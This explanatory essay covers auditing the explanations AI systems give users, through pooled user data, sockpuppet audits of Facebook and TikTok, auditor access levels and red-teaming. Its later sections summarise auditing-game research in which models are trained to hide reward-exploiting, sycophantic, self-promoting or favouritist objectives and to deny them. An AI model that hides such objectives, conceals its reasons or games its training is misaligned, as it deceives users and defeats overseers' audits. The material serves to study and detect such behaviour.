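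A tester must also know which factors to match. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that observed up to 893 features in Facebook's system for placing advertisements, and providers are unwilling to publish complete lists. Users could pool their results, but they would have to share details such as their savings.

Another assumption is that explanations are logically complete, as the strict reading requires, but many real ones aren't. Facebook's button for explaining advertisements is one example, and Google has a similar feature, according to AlgorithmWatch's *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*. If two people share the interest that Facebook names and only one of them sees the advertisement, that doesn't contradict the explanation, because Facebook never claimed that everyone with that interest would see it. Recommendations cause a further problem, because a lender must either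 approve or refuse an application, but recommending one video doesn't mean rejecting another.

Le Merrer and Trédan assumed that a provider's reasons must be complete because this makes deception as hard as possible. If a provider can mislead someone under that assumption, it can do so more easily without it. The assumption strengthens their proof that one explanation is not enough, but it also makes contradictions between explanations look easier to spot than they are in practice. Providers could meet the stricter standard of complete reasons. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes a system whose explanations always follow the rules that made the prediction, unlike LIME's approximations.

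AlgorithmWatch takes the proof to mean that services' explanations of themselves "cannot be trusted". That is fair if it means they can't be taken on trust, but the proof doesn't show that any particular explanation is false. An honest lender and a dishonest one could send the applicant the same letter. Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptography would eventually make it possible to tell the two apart. *ExpProof* (2025) has since proposed a way to prove that an explanation was computed correctly, but the method can't detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions.

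### Choosing among several true reasons

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool wants doctors to understand the tool's mistakes, so both sides want the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision. The bank therefore has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, and it may not need to lie to do so.

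Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision generally has no single true reason that an applicant could demand, because there is no unique way to divide responsibility among dozens of interacting factors. LIME, a common explanation method, is based on how the model behaves close to the applicant's case. SHAP, another common method, compares the applicant with a reference group. Both approaches are defensible, but they can give different explanations of the same decision.

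Researchers applied four explanation methods to a model's prediction about one person's income, which was based on 12 facts. One version of SHAP gave age a large role, while a method called DiCE gave the most weight to capital gains. The methods measure different things, so both results could be correct. But a bank that is free to choose its method could choose which of these explanations the customer hears.

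Explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if..." offer even more choice. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of them for every individual. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that €3,000 less debt would have been enough. That may be true, but it may also be true that she would have got the loan if she had been ten years older, which she would want to know if she suspected discrimination. She can confirm the statement about debt without learning that her age also mattered.

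These explanations also depend heavily on the model. Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate explanations for a typical customer, then tried the suggested changes on a second model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half worked, although the two models were about equally accurate (76% and 74%). If the service changes its model during the year an applicant needs to pay off €3,000, paying it off may no longer work.

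In a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations from a properly trained model were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing useful. A detailed chart of contributing factors, such as SHAP produces, is therefore no evidence that the model is any good.

Even an outside examiner may struggle to tell whether a provider has cherry-picked its explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the provider's own criterion, such as changing the fewest facts. The paper considers examiners with three levels of access, from the explanations alone to the full procedure for producing them. Detection was very limited even with full access. Reasonable choices of method and settings often changed the explanations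 more than cherry-picking did, so the cherry-picked ones didn't stand out on the usual measures of quality.

Hinns and colleagues recommend standardising the procedure in advance so that others can reproduce it. Bordt and colleagues go further and advise examiners to ignore the explanations. To check whether an explanation relates to the model at all, an examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. With that access, she can test for discrimination directly with cases she chooses. In the club-door example, the two guests likewise needed only the decisions to show that the club was hiding something. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that such access would answer every legal question. They also expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to understand directly, though they knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

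Their advice is sound for someone who can query the model, but the refused applicant has only the letter. Even a self-serving reason from the lender can be useful to her. If the letter overstates her debts, she can dispute the figure without knowing anything about the model. If she still wants the loan, she can ask whether the lender will honour the €3,000 figure and for how long. A written commitment would be more useful to her than a fuller account of the model, because she could hold the lender to it. But if she suspects the real reason was her age, neither step will help, and she will need to know how the lender treated other people.

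## Pooling explanations from many users

The refused applicant could start by looking for other people who have applied to the same lender. A group of 1,000, including her, might share the figures from their applications, the lender's decisions and the reasons it gave. If the lender's stated reason for refusing her was debts above 40% of income, the group can find every other member with debts above that level and check whether the lender refused them too. It can then check the other 999 letters in the same way.

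Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases a group must pool to grade the provider's explanations as a whole. They assume that the group sees only the cases, the decisions and the explanations.

### What the group measures

In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region and a rule. The region is the set of cases that the explanation covers, including the one it explains. The rule gives a predicted decision for every case in the region. A letter might amount to "we refuse applicants whose debts are 40% to 50% of their income and whose accounts are less than a year old". The ranges for debts and account age define the region, and the rule is "refuse". Anchors, a widely used explanation method, produces explanations of this kind. LIME's rules are more complicated because they weigh several factors against each other within a small neighbourhood.

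Their name for a rule's error rate within its region is the local loss. Write *f* for the lender's model, *R* for the region in applicant *x*'s letter, *g* for the rule and *x′* for another applicant picked at random:

*L*(*x*) = probability that *g*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*), given that *x′* is in *R*

To grade the lender, the group chooses a threshold, *γ*, at which an error becomes unacceptable. The explainability loss is the share of all explanations that reach it:

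*L*_*γ* = probability that *L*(*x*) ≥ *γ*

If the threshold is 20%, and 5% of the lender's letters contain rules that fail for at least 20% of the people they cover, the explainability loss is 5%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this measure over an average because an average can't distinguish a lender whose letters are all slightly wrong from one whose letters are mostly right but sometimes badly wrong.

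How hard the task is depends on the locality, *λ*, which is the smallest share of all cases that any of the explanations covers. The group can test an explanation only on members it covers, and a narrow explanation may cover only the member who received it.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the rule in the applicant's letter covers 1 applicant in 10,000. A group of 10,000 random applicants would contain, on average, one person who could test it. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the group would need about 30,000 members. But one person's case is little evidence of how often the rule fails. To tell a rule that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time, the group would need about 100 people covered by the rule, which means about a million members.

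Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove an upper and a lower bound on the number of cases. The upper bound comes from a method that divides the cases in two and tests the explanations from one part on the cases in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, the method needs at most this many cases:

1 ÷ *ε*₂² + 1 ÷ (*λ* × *γ*² × *ε*₁²)

*ε*₁ is the margin the group allows around the threshold, as a fraction of *γ*, and *ε*₂ is the error it allows in the final share. With a locality of 1 in 10,000, a threshold of 20%, an *ε*₁ of 10% (rules with errors between 18% and 22% count as borderline) and an *ε*₂ of 5%, the first term is 400 and the second is 25 million. Almost all of the total therefore comes from the need to find enough people inside each region.

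The lower bound applies to every method the group might use. Whatever it chooses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which its estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than:

*c*₀ ÷ (*ε* × *λ*^(1 − *c*₁*ε*))

Here *ε* is the larger of the two margins, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. When *ε* is small, the exponent on *λ* is close to 1, so both bounds grow roughly as 1 ÷ *λ*. Auditing explanations that cover a tenth as many people therefore takes about ten times as much data.

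That is a rate of growth, not a group size. With a locality of 1 in 10,000, the constants in the published proof guarantee failure only for groups of fewer than 200. The upper bound is 25 million, so the two theorems show only that the group would need between 200 and 25 million members in the worst case.

A group might hope to make up for having little evidence about each letter by combining many letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg considered this approach, and a simplified example shows why it can fail. At lender A, every rule is wrong for 15% of the people it covers. At lender B, 70% of the rules are never wrong and the other 30% are wrong half the time. With a threshold of 20%, the explainability loss is zero for A and 30% for B. But if the group finds only one other person covered by each rule, it will see about 15% of the rules fail at both lenders.

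The group can detect the difference only if it finds at least two people per region. With two people, both will contradict the rule in 2.25% of A's letters and 7.5% of B's. The proof uses a more complex version of the same idea, in which the group can't tell which kind of lender it is dealing with even if it finds several people per region.

### Rules that cover almost nobody

To show how low locality can go, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built an example where every case lies on one of three spheres, one just inside the next. The model approves the cases on the inner and outer spheres and refuses those on the middle one. An explanation covers a ball around one case and separates approvals from refusals with a straight boundary, roughly as LIME and several related methods do. The spheres curve too much inside a large ball for a straight boundary to follow them, so an accurate explanation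 has to use a small ball, which contains very few cases.

For a case on the outer sphere, they prove that the rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers no more than 3^(1−*d*) of all cases, where *d* is the number of features. With 10 features, the limit is about 1 case in 20,000. With 24 features, it is about 1 in 94 billion, and 94 billion is more than ten times the number of people alive.

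The example proves that locality can collapse even for a simple model, but not that it does so for real loans, because lenders' customers are not arranged on spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect something similar with images, because a map of the pixels that mattered in one photograph applies to hardly any other photograph. They base this on published examples and did not measure the locality of a system in use.

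They also accept some exceptions. A group could audit explanations from Anchors, which looks for the widest region it can find, when the data is a table with few features. The lower bound itself assumes at least one feature that varies continuously, such as exact income. A lender that used only two yes/no factors would have just four kinds of applicant. Even if the rarest kind made up 5% of applicants, a group of 100 would probably include about five of them.

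SHAP is outside the framework because its explanations don't state which other cases they cover or what they predict for those cases. The bounds therefore don't apply to SHAP, but the group still has no rule to test.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations", which is too strong because they make an exception for small tables. They conclude more carefully that such a group can never guarantee trust in a model, and that an auditor would need more access to the model.

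An earlier approach starts from people who received the same explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposed two measures, which *DISCRET* (2024) restates with formulas. Consistency is the chance that another person with the same explanation got the same decision. Sufficiency is the chance that another person who satisfies the rule stated in the explanation got the same decision, whatever explanation they received.

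Suppose the lender tells five people that it based its decision on their debts being above 40% of income, then refuses four of them and approves one. Each refused applicant got the same decision as three of the other four, and the approved applicant got the same decision as none of them. The average consistency is (4 × 0.75 + 0) ÷ 5, or 0.6. It would be 1 if the stated basis fully determined the decision.

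This approach needs more data as the number of different explanations grows. A few hundred members would have plenty to compare if a lender picked from 30 standard reasons, but nothing to compare if it wrote a unique sentence for every applicant. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that too many explanations can make faithfulness unverifiable. Checking consistency also misses people who satisfy a rule but got a different letter, so a group should compare those cases as well.

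### What 35 volunteers found on Facebook

Researchers have pooled explanations from real services, though only for advertisements and video feeds, where people receive far more explanations than they do from lenders. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) studied Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, which Le Merrer and Trédan cite for its finding that the explanations were incomplete. Andreou's team wrote a Chrome extension that recorded each advertisement a user saw, along with its explanation. They recruited 35 colleagues and relatives and collected 26,173 advertisements.

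Most of the explanations had two parts. The first gave a reason, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second mentioned other possible reasons, always the user's age, gender and location. No explanation in the collection gave more than one targeting attribute in its first part. That looked suspicious, because Facebook let advertisers combine attributes from a list of hundreds. But the pooled explanations couldn't show whether attributes had been left out, since only Facebook and the advertisers knew what the advertisers had chosen.

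The researchers therefore ran 135 ad campaigns of their own, promoting holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice and aimed at their volunteers. They usually bid about three times the price that Facebook suggested. At least one volunteer was reached by 96 of the campaigns. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting themselves, they could check each explanation against it.

In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three particular attributes. Facebook's explanations never named more than one, even though every recipient had them all. When two attributes were of the same type, all 52 explanations collected named the more common one. If an advertisement was aimed at people interested in both video games and photography, the user would learn only about video games, the more common interest. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding a less sensitive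 one that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a phone.

Andreou and colleagues set no location in 65 campaigns, but every explanation for those ads still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people where the recipient was. They call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook said only that the location might have been a reason. They don't believe that Facebook meant to deceive anyone, and suspect that it filled in the user's current location automatically.

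One of their checks did not require running ads. Facebook had a page that listed the attributes it had inferred about each user. For 24 of the volunteers, the researchers found a total of 205 attributes that Facebook had used to explain ads but had never listed on that page. Anyone can look for this kind of mismatch when a provider describes the same data in two places.

The volunteers were not typical Facebook users, and only 14 of them supplied the explanations for the researchers' own campaigns. This limits what the study can show about how often explanations fail, but hardly affects its main finding. Andreou and colleagues point out that proving explanations lack a property such as completeness "only requires one example".

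### Fake accounts with known histories

Researchers can also check explanations using accounts whose behaviour they control. For *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts, known as sockpuppets, on TikTok, which had begun to give reasons for recommending videos. They compared these reasons with what each account had done and with information about the videos.

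One automated account had never posted a comment, but for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it, the explanation included the reason "You commented on similar videos". A human volunteer who read that might assume they had forgotten making a comment, but researchers can check an automated account's record. The audit shows that the stated reason was false, but not why TikTok chose those videos. The researchers also found generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, in every explanation.

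The 34% describes TikTok when Mousavi and colleagues collected their data, and such findings may not last. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating older audits of TikTok's recommendations, though not of its explanations. An earlier audit had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but more than three years later, the time an account spent watching a video mattered more. Using a different measure of similarity between videos could also change the conclusion.

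They also requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The list of watched videos was almost exactly right, but most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. An auditor who faults TikTok for not mentioning a "like" may therefore be asking about something that TikTok never recorded. Missing records don't excuse the explanations that Mousavi and colleagues found, however, because those cited comments that nobody had made.

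### Half a decade of donated explanations and more

Later researchers have relied on larger groups of volunteers. In data donation, people agree to share records of what a service showed them, often collected automatically by a browser extension. This captures what real people see, but researchers can't control what the volunteers do or which advertisers target them.

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) uses donated explanations to examine advertising under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires platforms to explain advertisements to users and keep a public archive of them. Users in Germany donated the 48,511 explanations through an extension called Who Targets Me. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook between 2017 and 2025, and 3,500 each came from Instagram, YouTube and X.

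Facebook and Instagram gave fairly consistent and detailed explanations. YouTube's were mostly generic, and X sometimes told users that no reason was available. The researchers also ran controlled experiments on YouTube and found that its explanations left out some of the targeting criteria.

They then compared the explanations with the public archives. Of the targeting attributes shown to users, 46.5% were missing from the matching entries in Google's archive, which covers YouTube, and 28.9% were missing from those in X's archive. Such a mismatch proves that at least one of the provider's two accounts is incomplete, but determining which one requires knowing the real targeting.

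Buying an advertisement used to be a good way to find out which criteria determine who sees it, but it is becoming less reliable. According to Benzaamia and colleagues, platforms increasingly let AI systems choose the audience, so even the advertiser may not know every criterion. In some of their experiments, the archives listed criteria the platform had added as if the advertiser had chosen them.

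### Why it is easier to catch a false explanation

The successful audits avoided the problem that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe because the auditors didn't try to estimate how well a rule fits everyone it covers. TikTok's statement about comments was about one account's past, which the auditors knew. On Facebook, the auditors knew the targeting because they had set it. In both cases, a single explanation could be wrong, however few people shared the user's circumstances.

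A group is also more likely to find a false rule than one might expect from the bounds, because it can check every member's letter against every other member's case. The group of 1,000 borrowers can pair one person's letter with another person's case in 999,000 ways. If each rule covers 1 applicant in 10,000, the letter's rule will cover the other person in about 100 of those pairs. If the rules are wrong for 15% of the people they cover, the group should find about 15 contradictions.

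If the group reads the lender's reasons strictly, each contradiction disproves a letter once they have ruled out innocent causes such as a mistyped income. Contradictions are also easier to find than incoherent pairs, because the second person only has to satisfy the rule in the first person's letter, rather than match them in every factor the lender admits to using.

Now suppose the group finds no contradictions. It has made about 100 comparisons, so the rules are unlikely to be wrong for 15% of the people they cover. But around 900 of the letters covered no other member, so the group has not tested them. There is about a 90% chance that the refused applicant's letter is one of these, in which case the group has some evidence about the lender's letters on average but none about hers.

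### Who joins, and what they have to share

These calculations assume that the members are a random sample of applicants, but refused borrowers are more likely to join such a group than those who got the loan. If everyone in the group was refused, they can't find a contradiction in a rule that ends in refusal, because only an approved applicant can contradict it. Her neighbour with the heavier debts would therefore help the group more than another hundred people who were refused.

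Selection matters less when a single contradiction is enough, as it was on Facebook, but it matters a great deal if the group wants to report a percentage. If other cases contradict 15% of members' letters, that doesn't mean 15% of all the lender's letters are wrong, since people with odd-looking letters may have been more eager to join.

Privacy is harder to protect for loans than for advertisements. Andreou and colleagues limited their extension to advertising data, and Benzaamia and colleagues used a donated sample with nothing that identified the users. A group of borrowers can leave out names too, but a detailed financial profile can still identify someone, and the group can't test a rule about debts without knowing people's debts. Members could share ranges, such as debts of 40% to 50% of income, but the group would then miss contradictions near the edges of each range.

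The provider can make collection difficult, whether or not it means to. Facebook usually stopped delivering explanations after about ten requests an hour, so Andreou and colleagues had to slow their extension down. Changes to Facebook's pages left gaps in the later German data. TikTok banned five of the automated accounts during the 2025 audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that Mosnar and colleagues had to give up there. They suspect that faulty proxy servers contributed to the bans by making accounts appear to be in the wrong country. The banned accounts were fake, so the bans are not evidence that platforms punish real users for donating data.

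Some tools let users lead an audit. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes WeAudit, a platform on which people compare AI-generated output and report what they consider harmful or biased. The university argues that ordinary users should be involved because they know the situations in which they use AI systems and run into problems that a small team of experts would miss. In the study *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people used the platform for three weeks to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers then interviewed ten people who work on such systems about the platform's design.

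IndieLabel, the tool in *End-User Audits*, reduces the work for each person. A user rates a few of a system's outputs, and the tool predicts how that user would rate the rest and shows where the user and the system are likely to disagree. Seventeen people without technical training tried it on a model that rates how toxic online comments are.

Both tools were built to find bad outputs, which users can often recognise on sight, but a false explanation may look reasonable until someone compares it with another person's case. To adapt such a tool for loan letters, a group would need to collect the exact wording of each reason, the date, the decision and the figures the reason refers to. Members could then search for approved applicants who fit the rule given for someone else's refusal, starting with the broadest rules because they cover the most people.

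## Outside auditors and red teams

To test the reason given in a rejection letter, a group of borrowers needs someone to join who was approved even though the same reason applied to them. An auditor with access to the lender's model can invent such an applicant and see the decision immediately. Auditors may also see information that users can't work out for themselves, such as the instructions a bank has given its chatbot. How well they can check an explanation depends largely on the access the provider gives them.

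### What each kind of access lets an auditor test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access is the kind users have. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its activations and weights (the numbers set by training), and lets them train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the company's information about the system, including its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

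The table matches more specific kinds of access to the tests of explanations they make possible.

| What the auditor gets | Test of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Thousands of queries | Change the stated reason in many cases and measure how often the decision changes as the explanation implies |
| A model version that stays fixed | Repeat a surprising result, knowing that an update did not cause it |
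| The full chain of thought | Look for factors that the chain of thought mentions but the summary or the final explanation leaves out |
| The model's internals | Look for an undisclosed factor in the activations, suppress it and see whether the decision changes |
| The training data | Check whether past decisions could have taught the model to use a factor that the explanation omits |
| Company records | Compare the explanation with the system's actual inputs and instructions |

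Company records could help the man with the loan most. If the bank has told its chatbot to favour savings accounts, an auditor can read that instruction in a file in a minute. For the refused applicant, an auditor could check whether her age was among the model's inputs. If it was, the auditor would also have to run her case with different ages to see whether age affected the decision. If it wasn't, the lender still wouldn't be cleared, because another input, such as the year she opened her first bank account, could stand in for age.

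### What queries alone can miss

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, because an AI system accepts too many to try them all. The auditor can therefore miss rare failures. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a chatbot's refusal might come from a filter that the chatbot's explanation doesn't mention. A developer who knows the tests can correct the output on those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

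Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access to a model's internals with a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect examples in which the chatbot treats conservatives and liberals alike, but the next example might be different. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't treat them differently. An auditor could similarly look for an applicant's age in a lender's neural network. Finding it would prove less than failing to find it, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use in its decision. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

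*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about queries and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work with any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the provider gives auditors the same system it gives users. The two papers are largely compatible, since neither treats queries as useless and the later one leaves open when an audit needs deeper access.

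Providers can object that deeper access might leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take a copy away. Auditors could run their tests remotely, develop them on a mock model for the provider to run on the real one, or work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

### Red-teaming an explanation

A red team looks for inputs that make a system fail. Many look for dangerous or offensive output, but the same approach works for explanations if the team counts a mismatch between the system's stated reason and its behaviour as a failure.

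An auditor can find such gaps by planting a known cause, as researchers do with hints, and can put it in a place users can't reach. Suppose an auditor sends 200 customer questions to the bank's chatbot, several times each, with and without an instruction to favour savings accounts. The instruction reliably changes 60 of the answers, and the chatbot mentions it in 15 of the 60 explanations. The other 45, or 75%, omit a cause that the auditor knows affected the answer.

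The team can also reword the request for an explanation. It might ask "Why did you recommend savings?" in one copy of a conversation and "List everything that affected your advice" in another. If the second reply includes a factor that the first left out, the team can test whether that factor changes the advice. Follow-up questions are worth testing too. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. The paper is about safety tests in general, but a chatbot's stated reasons could also change during a conversation.

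The auditor can test sensitive factors such as age, sex and religion by repeating the paired test that Arcuschin and colleagues ran on synthetic applications, but starting from the lender's real applications. When changing a factor reverses the decision, the auditor checks whether either explanation mentions that factor.

An auditor can search more systematically by running a counterfactual test on one letter after another, for example by lowering an applicant's debts step by step to see whether the refusal ever turns into an approval. White-box access can speed this up, because the auditor can calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output and use that to find a case that contradicts the letter. Casper and colleagues report that guided search of this kind finds failures in image systems much more effectively than unguided search. Guided search is harder with text, because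 nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. The method suits a lender's neural network better than a chatbot, because many of the network's inputs are numbers.

If a red team searches for a month and finds 30 false explanations, it has shown that the AI system can produce them, but they may be very rare. To estimate how common they are, an auditor must also test a random sample of the explanations that real users receive.

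### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test whether auditors would discover a hidden cause by running auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret and other groups investigate it without knowing what the secret is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers and to conceal that objective. Of the four teams that investigated, the three that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

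That supports the case for deeper access, but with only four teams the evidence is weak. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the overall result can't show which mattered more.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the secret can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly promoting itself. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, so asking a model directly would usually not reveal it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by naming ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

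The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could do roughly what a person can do in a chat window. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. Another tool let the agent write the first words of the investigated model's reply. This made almost no difference on its own, but success rose to 51.6% when a second model supplied a variety of openings.

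A third tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own. One of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it wrote as the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism, which it rarely did with ordinary chat alone.

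These three tools use only inputs and outputs, and they beat every tool that read or altered the model's internals. This fits with CHIVE, where tools for reading activations did not help predict the effects of edits. Sometimes the internal tools found a useful clue, but the agent failed to use it. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool highlighted features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

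The researchers tried to make the models more honest by altering their activations in a direction associated with honest answers, but this lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. When users press a chatbot to admit its "real" reason, the confession can likewise be as unfaithful as a denial.

*AuditBench* weakens the case for examining internals, but it shows little about the value of company records or training data, because the agent had neither. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same clues. How the audited models were trained also made a large difference. The hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat with these models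 by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models future systems will resemble most, so an audit that finds no hidden objective is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### When one explanation is enough

An auditor can learn a great deal about some simple models from a single explanation. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examined how far explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model uses a particular feature, such as age.

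Without explanations, the auditor can search for pairs of cases that differ only in age but get different decisions. If 1% of pairs differing only in age get different decisions, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

Now suppose the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_*d*_*x*_*d*_ + *b*

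The lender approves the application if the score is above zero. With each decision, the provider also gives a counterfactual explanation, which here means the closest possible case that would have received the opposite decision. "Closest" refers to the straight-line distance across all the features together. The shortest path to the boundary between refusal and approval meets it at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight:

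*x′* − *x* = *t* × *w*

Here *x* is the original case, *x′* is the counterfactual one and *t* is a number that sets the size of the change. The age in the explanation changes if the weight on age isn't zero and stays the same otherwise, so the auditor needs only one query.

Suppose income, debt and age are on a common scale with weights of 2, −1 and −2, and an applicant scores −9. Raising her income by 2 units adds 4 points, lowering her debt by 1 adds 1, and lowering her age by 2 adds 4, which brings the score to zero. The nearest approved case lies just beyond that point and is younger than her, so the model must use age.

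This is compatible with the bouncer problem, in which one explanation can never expose a hidden factor, because Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider answers truthfully. They also assume that the provider and the auditor agree on the type of explanation in advance, and that the auditor knows the model is linear. The refused applicant can't rely on any of these assumptions. Her letter says that €3,000 less debt would have been enough, which changes only one fact. If the lender's model were linear and gave weight to anything besides debt, the closest approved case would differ in those other facts too. The lender's statement could still be true, but it would be a different kind of counterfactual, and the one-query test wouldn't work on it.

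Explanations also help with decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions. If the provider reveals the path of questions behind each decision, the auditor can check whether any of them involves age and then try cases that take other paths. In one experiment on credit data, checking for sex rather than age took an average of 54 queries this way, compared with 905 for random testing. The regions that Anchors supplies can be useless in the worst case, but typical ones more than halved the number of queries needed on income data.

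If the provider lies, much of this advantage disappears. A provider that answers every query with a different model that would pass the audit will escape detection. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

A provider might instead give true decisions and false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. The auditor can then check the explanations, but it may not be worth the effort. By the formula in *XAudit*, confirming the accuracy of one Anchors rule to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 cases, while looking directly for the effect of age takes only 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without Anchors when the provider is likely to lie, which is close to the advice Bordt and colleagues give about explanations in general.

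### Who audits, and on what terms

Many independent researchers have no agreement with the provider and work through ordinary accounts that the provider can close, as TikTok did during the audit of its recommendations. A safe harbour, in which the provider promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts over good-faith testing, would reduce this risk. Researchers also need a flaw disclosure process, so that their findings reach someone who can act on them. A useful report of a false explanation would include the input, the output, the explanation, the date, the model's name and the repeated runs that contradict the explanation. Neither a safe harbour nor a disclosure process gives researchers access to a model's internals or to company records.

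Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside an AI company, could see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. With that access, evaluators could run nearly every test of explanations described here if they chose to. But Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled.

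The table compares this pledge with three other recent measures.

| Measure | Status | What the outsider examines | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | Safety practices, with the details unsettled | Still under negotiation in October 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Whether the company's safety controls and monitoring work | A committee of the company's board |
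| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act, which is about catastrophic risk | Two state offices and, in redacted form, the public |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration required from 2029 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The audited company |

None of the four requires anyone to test the explanations that users receive.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord. It describes controls for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are also supposed to monitor whether their models behave as people intend. An evaluator might count misleading explanations as unintended behavior, but doesn't have to look for them.

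In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece from 6 November, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a follow-up to the accord, a new federal task force that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That report could lead to more specific requirements, but it is not a commitment to test explanations.

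The Illinois law is stricter, but it addresses much larger dangers than a misleading letter. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any deviations. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

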